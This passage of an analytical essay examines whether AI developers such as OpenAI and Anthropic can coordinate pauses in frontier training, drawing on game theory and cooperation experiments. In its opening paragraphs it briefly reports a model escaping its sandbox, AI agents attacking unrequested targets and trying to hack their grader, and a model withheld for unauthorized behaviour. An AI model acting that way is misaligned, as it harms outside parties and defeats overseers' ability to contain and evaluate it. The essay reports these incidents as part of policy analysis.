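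In August, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, Amodei described the incident as a swarm of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the system that graded them. OpenAI gives a second reason for the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own framework.

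The pause burdened OpenAI. According to Constantin, the new monitoring alone added about 20% to computing needs. According to an AI-assisted summary of a later company post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. But OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop and fix the problem, since its models had just attacked outsiders. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, so the pause did not keep it off the market for long.

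### Agreement in September

That month, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was then so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position might give up less than usual by training more slowly, since it could use the freed capacity to serve customers.

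The next day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step.

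Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reports. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. The company was already postponing its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. The two leaders agreed on slowing down in general, but the step they were both willing to take immediately did not require either of them to slow down.

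On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The company gave up a finished product, at least for a while, but released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Waiting may have protected OpenAI's business, since customers might have been reluctant to rely on a model that went beyond its instructions.

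A day later, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord shows that rivals can agree on procedures, which is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

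### Six weeks at Anthropic

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches human intentions). No security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

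Amodei announced two other measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The 14-day wait was an experiment, and much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

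Amodei still opposed a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defended this position with an example. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. However, if employees at another company believe the reverse, both companies will keep racing.

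Another user asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Outsiders cannot easily check, because they do not know when the company would otherwise have started.

### What a delay costs

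No one has published a figure for the cost of these six weeks, but Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of its possible scale. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company was earning revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year in November. Six weeks at that rate is about $9.3 billion. Anthropic didn't lose this amount, because customers could still use its existing models.

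The larger cost would come later, if the next model reaches customers six weeks late. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that pace, revenue grows by about a third every six weeks. If the delay set all of this growth back six weeks, revenue at any given time would be about a quarter lower, or roughly $20 billion a year at November's level. This estimate is pessimistic because growth depends on more than new models, Anthropic had warned investors that growth might slow sharply, and the company could make up some of the time in later stages of training.

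Another possible cost is computing capacity that Anthropic has to pay for whether or not it trains a new model. Its spending commitments came to nearly $900 billion. But it can use the computers for other research or to serve customers while it waits.

A company's market value includes the profits that investors expect from its future models, so falling even slightly behind competitors could be expensive. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, reports on November 10 and 11 put its target value at up to $1.02 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation*, 2026) and at $1.4 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). A week earlier, The Straits Times had cited media reports of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Even at $1.02 trillion, a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost shareholders about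 $10 billion.

Investors did not seem to expect such a loss. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, a gain of over $80 billion for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The rise may have had other causes, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen below their initial price and recovered. But it is hard to explain if shareholders saw the delay as a major sacrifice. Anthropic had also completed its listing 11 days earlier, so the announcement could not reduce the proceeds, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, puts at $81 billion.

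Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay would cut its lead almost in half unless the rival slowed down too.

### What a delay achieves

The delay may do much less to slow AI as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of its length. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic was delaying one training run while its other research continued.

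This estimate concerns timing, while Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. A short delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the next model. But the estimate means that a developer can make a large commercial sacrifice without giving the world much more time.

The 14-day waiting period may have a larger effect. If Anthropic's wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

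Critics wanted far more restraint. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race. This commitment is also conditional, but it starts with a pause, whereas the promises in Anthropic's appendix require evidence about competitors first.

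In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of staying near the front so that others will copy its safety practices. He argues that the strategy also encourages them to race, and he considers the practices inadequate anyway. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

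### Did any developer hold back because its rivals did?

The delays and the promises differ in whether they depend on rivals:

| Case | Stated reason | Known cost | Depended on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards, May 2025 | Its own policy | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | No |
| GPT-5.6 released in stages, June 2026 | Government request | Not public | No |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Security incident and hacking ability | Lost training time; about 20% more computing for monitoring | Not stated |
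| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | Model fell short of company standards | A postponed product, with a later model out in November | Not stated |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Higher standards for security and alignment | At least six weeks on the next model | Not stated |
| Anthropic's promises to delay, since February 2026 | Collective risk | No delay publicly attributed to them | Yes |

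OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays in the second half of 2026, so they did more than talk about restraint. But a delay can serve a developer's own interests. If a serious accident would reduce Anthropic's value by $200 billion, and six weeks of extra work made one 5 percentage points less likely, the delay would save $10 billion on average, slightly more than six weeks' revenue. A selfish company might then choose to wait even if it knew its rivals would continue, in which case the decision is not a social dilemma.

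Developers have copied each other's safeguards when this required little sacrifice, as with safety frameworks in 2023 and embedded evaluators in 2026. Even then, they may have been competing for staff rather than cooperating conditionally. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. A company that adopts a safeguard to attract staff would have the same reason to adopt it if no rival had promised anything in return.

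The two companies' delays in the autumn are the closest thing to mutual restraint. RogerDearnaley pointed out that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. Anthropic would therefore have lost less by waiting, which might have influenced its decision, but the company did not give this as a reason.

The record is also incomplete, because companies announce their delays but seldom disclose when they considered waiting and went ahead. Anthropic's conduct before it resumes pretraining in January could be more revealing. If a competitor pulls ahead and Anthropic still waits, its restraint does not depend on its rivals, at least over six weeks. Starting early and citing the competition would show that the delay was conditional on what rivals did.

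## How far the experiments carry over to AI developers

The median jackpot on *Golden Balls* was £4,300, while a developer that breaks a pause could gain billions. Two simple ways of extending the show's results to stakes that large give very different answers.

One way to extrapolate to higher stakes is to assume that cooperation stays flat. Van den Assem and colleagues found that it levelled off at about 45%, and they could not reject a flat rate above £1,500. The prediction for £1 billion is then also about 45%.

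The other is to continue the downward trend that they fitted to all the jackpots. It falls by about 5 percentage points per natural-log unit, meaning each time the jackpot grows by a factor of about 2.72. The distance from £4,300 to £1 billion is

ln(1,000,000,000 / 4,300) ≈ 12.36 units

A straight line would fall by 62 points over that distance and end below zero. The researchers' statistical model, a probit, avoids this by converting each probability into a position on a bell curve, where 50% is 0, 16% is about −1 and 2% is about −2. Near the middle of this scale, 5 percentage points are worth about 0.125. Starting from 45%, or −0.13, the position at £1 billion is

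−0.13 − 12.36 × 0.125 ≈ −1.67

which converts back to a cooperation rate of about 5%.

| Jackpot | If cooperation is flat | If the fitted trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| £4,300 | 45% | 45% |
| £100,000 | 45% | 30% |
| £1 million | 45% | 21% |
| £1 billion | 45% | 5% |

The data don't show which of these predictions is right. Even at the top of the show's range of stakes, there were too few contestants to distinguish 45% from 30%, and £1 billion is nearly 10,000 times the largest jackpot.

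Pounds may also not be the right unit. The median jackpot was worth almost 11 weeks of median pay, and 11 weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its November 2026 rate came to about $17 billion. The largest jackpot was worth nearly five years' pay, or about $390 billion on the same comparison. If people judge a sum against their income, a gain of several billion dollars is well within the show's range. Revenue is a crude substitute for pay, but the choice of unit matters as much as the choice of curve.

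### Groups instead of individuals

Unlike game show finalists, who decide for themselves, boards and management teams decide for companies. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games that give players reasons both to cooperate and to compete, and found that groups were generally more competitive. The gap was larger when members made a joint decision, when interests conflicted severely and when participants could talk freely, all of which could apply to rival companies. The gap was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate.

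Whether the opponent is a group or an individual also matters. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* describes an experiment with all four pairings of groups and individuals, in which play was most competitive when a group faced another group. People may behave this way even without a real shared interest. In *Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, Böhm, Rothermund and Kirchkamp found that making people think of themselves as members of an arbitrary group was enough to increase defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

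Psychologists usually attribute groups' lower rate of cooperation, compared with individuals, to greed and fear. Members reassure each other that taking advantage of a cooperator serves the group, and they expect other groups to be hostile. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, add a simpler explanation. If each person has a 50% chance of noticing that defecting always pays more, and the others follow whoever notices, a group of three defects with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. In a company with a strategy department, someone will certainly notice if defecting pays more.

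But their experiment shows that groups can be more cooperative than individuals when defecting is dangerous. They had 202 people, mostly students, play repeatedly, either alone or in groups of three. In one version, each combination of choices led to a guaranteed loss. In the other, each side could pay for protection that reduced both sides' risk of a large loss, and the risk disappeared if both paid. Average losses were the same in both versions. Groups were 48 percentage points less likely than individuals to cooperate when the losses were guaranteed, but 31 points more likely when they were uncertain.

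Recordings of the groups' discussions suggest why. When losses were certain, 13 of 14 groups accepted every proposal to defect. When losses were uncertain, 11 of 30 groups rejected at least one, often because a member preferred the safer choice. Gong and colleagues suggest that members also feared they would feel guilty and be blamed if they talked the group into a gamble that went wrong.

This result is encouraging for AI safety, but it may not carry over well to AI developers. Each participant had about $30 at stake in a game, and the researchers paid game earnings to only about one person in five. In a company, fear of blame can also discourage caution instead of encouraging it. A director who proposes a pause may be blamed if a rival takes the market, which could happen much sooner than a catastrophe.

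Other experiments find that the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals depends on the game. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008) studied chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides. Groups were more competitive than individuals in the ordinary version, but not when the researchers made the payoffs for mutual defection very low.

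Repetition and communication can also help groups cooperate. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel) found that two-person teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals, and cooperated more stably, when there was no known last round and each side could see exactly what the other had done. In *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel 2018), opponents could talk freely before a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, and between 95% and 100% cooperated in the first round, whether they played in teams or alone. We therefore need to know what game AI developers are playing to predict whether collective decisions make them more or less cooperative.

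### When both developers would suffer a catastrophe

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates always does better by defecting. This may not be true of AI development if racing could cause a disaster that also ruins the winner.

Suppose two developers split a prize of 100 equally if both pause or both race, but a lone racer takes it all. Each loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, which has no chance of happening if both pause, a 10% chance if one races and a 12% chance if both do. A lone racer then expects 100 − 0.10 × 1,000, or zero, while the developer that paused expects −100. If both race, each expects 50 − 0.12 × 1,000, or −70.

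| Risks of 10% and 12% | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 50, 50 | −100, 0 |
| **Developer races** | 0, −100 | −70, −70 |

Here, even a developer that cares only about its own payoff does best to pause if its rival pauses. If the rival races, the developer does best to race too, because racing then wins it half the prize and adds only 2 percentage points to the risk. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do, and pausing is better if the chance that the rival pauses is above 37.5%.

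Now suppose that the risks are 1% and 1.2%, with the same prize and the same cost of a catastrophe:

| Risks of 1% and 1.2% | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 50, 50 | −10, 90 |
| **Developer races** | 90, −10 | 38, 38 |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

The switch comes when a lone racer creates a 5% risk, because the expected loss of 50 then cancels the extra half of the prize. Multiplying both the prize and the loss from a catastrophe by a million leaves this cutoff at 5%, but doubling only the prize raises it to 10%. The prize therefore matters only relative to the possible loss. Beliefs about the risk probably matter more, because they vary so much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance.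 These estimates cover the total risk from AI, and people may disagree even more about the risk that one company adds by racing.

Two developers who agree about the prize can therefore think they are in different games. A developer that believes the risk is 1% will race whatever its rival does. A rival that believes the risk is 10% would prefer a mutual pause, but its best reply is to race if it expects the other to, so the less worried developer determines the outcome for both.

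### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

Roussel and colleagues study two countries choosing between a race to superintelligence and a moratorium. They find that a pause becomes rational for both if the perceived harm from losing control is great enough. If the perceived harm is lower, the result may be a race, or a situation like the high-risk matrix, where both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will break it. When one country is ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

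Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making a catastrophe worse does not deter anyone once a winner-takes-all race is under way. Suppose the risk in the high-risk matrix were 12% whether one developer races or both do. Against a rival that is certain to race, racing is then worth 50 − 120 and pausing is worth −120. Racing is better by 50 however bad the catastrophe is, because the expected loss from it is the same either way.

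The cancellation is correct only if the rival races anyway. Against a rival that would pause, racing is worth 100 − 120, or −20, compared with 50 for pausing. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for a final decision to deploy a system that a rival is about to deploy too. It is weaker for developers who can still slow down and see how others respond. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI did pause training after its models attacked outsiders in August 2026, though it had its own reasons.

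Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant pace, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both companies' profits permanently. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The companies can keep pace with safety indefinitely only if the rate of disasters when both race, λ, satisfies

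λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Racing at all times is an equilibrium only if λ is no higher than (1 − g)α. In one of their illustrations, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The companies race if λ is below 0.5. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier.

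In this model, a trillion-dollar industry has the same cutoffs as a billion-dollar one, because multiplying both companies' profits by the same number also multiplies what they would lose in a disaster by that number.

### Repeated contact, permanent leads and secret progress

Developers face each other again with every new model, so they can retaliate. If the low-risk game repeats with each generation, mutual restraint requires a discount factor of at least (90 − 50)/(90 − 38), or about 0.77, by the formula for repeated games. Companies that value the next round at 0.95 of the present one meet this condition.

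Developers may not meet this condition if the rivalry could end. If each round has some chance of giving one developer a permanent lead, a company has to multiply 0.95 by the chance that another round will matter. Restraint fails once the chance of the rivalry ending in a given round exceeds about 19%. A company that is sure the next model will settle the race is like a player in a single very large round, where the threat of retaliation is useless.

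Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would become permanent. Tan assumes that the second company to reach human-level AI gets almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Leads among American developers have been short so far, but automated AI research could make them longer.

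Secrecy is another problem. The vitamin cartel could check its members' sales against customs statistics, but no public record shows how capable a company's unreleased models are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, where L is the delay between developing a model and deploying it, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. If L is six months and g is one half, the lead is worth three months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can sustain restraint only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing progress before deployment.

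Public statements might help rivals trust each other. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps everyone know that others see a possible need for coordination. That could matter in the high-risk game, where a developer only has to believe that its rival is more than 37.5% likely to pause. But signers give up little by signing, and Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

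### An experiment with a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play companies developing a technology. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever had moved further won 100 units. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a winner's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development.

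Players chose unsafe development about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and seemed more likely to choose it when they were behind. The effect of being behind was only borderline significant, and the researchers found both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the evidence is provisional. It fits the possibility that a developer in the lead will pause while one that is behind keeps racing.

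The design may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. One unsafe choice in nine rounds carried only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum was 90%. Against an opponent who always played safe, that one choice won the whole prize and raised the expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. Players were therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than their opponents, which may be more realistic than an all-or-nothing decision to race. However, a setback affected only the player who had it, so the experiment did not include a shared catastrophe.

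### Why the experiments might be informative

AI developers' own behavior provides little evidence, because they have made only a few public decisions to hold back, and each has several possible explanations. By contrast, researchers have observed thousands of people choosing between cooperation and real money, and some of those people gave up sums that mattered to them. No experiment or game show has found an amount at which everybody defects, so there is no particular reason to expect one just above the largest prize studied.

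Executives also face some of the same pressures as contestants. Those who publicly call for restraint would look dishonest if they broke an agreement, and they would have to keep dealing with the regulators, employees and rivals they had misled. Explicit promises were the best predictor of splitting on *Golden Balls*, even though contestants could break them without formal penalty.

Developers also have advantages that the contestants lacked. They can negotiate for months instead of 20 seconds, admit inspectors, and hold back in small steps while they watch each other. If racing is as dangerous as many of them say, they have a selfish reason to want a mutual pause. About 45% of strangers split large jackpots without these advantages, so that figure could underestimate how often companies would cooperate.

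### Why they might not be

Contestants knew how much money was at stake and that splitting was the generous choice. If an AI developer's leaders think they are more careful than their rivals, they may believe that racing is the responsible choice. Guilt then gives them no reason to stop and may even push them to go faster, so they could refuse to pause even if they were as conscientious as any contestant who split £50,000.

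AI executives who chose to cooperate would also be giving up other people's money, and would have to justify the sacrifice to investors and to employees who own shares. A contestant can be generous without asking anyone. Most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in the decision, while in the experiments the losses from mutual defection generally fell on the players themselves.

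A pause is also harder to achieve with more developers, because any one of them can prevent it by racing. If a company had four rivals and each independently had a 45% chance of pausing, the chance that all four would pause is 0.45⁴, or about 4%. If the company needed to be at least 37.5% sure that nobody else would race, as in the high-risk game, each rival would have to be about 78% likely to pause.

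Competition may also change which developers make the decision. A game show contestant who splits and loses doesn't affect who appears in the next episode, but a developer that holds back while others continue may lose customers, staff and funding until it no longer trains frontier models. Even if half of all developers were willing to cooperate at the start, most of those still at the frontier a few years later might be ones that were unwilling.

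Because of these objections, neither the 45% cooperation rate nor any other rate from the experiments should be used as a forecast for AI developers. The objections apply less to comparisons between conditions, such as the finding that people respond more to cooperation they can see than to cooperation they have to guess at. A company deciding whether to match a rival's pause also has to guess if it cannot tell whether the rival has stopped.
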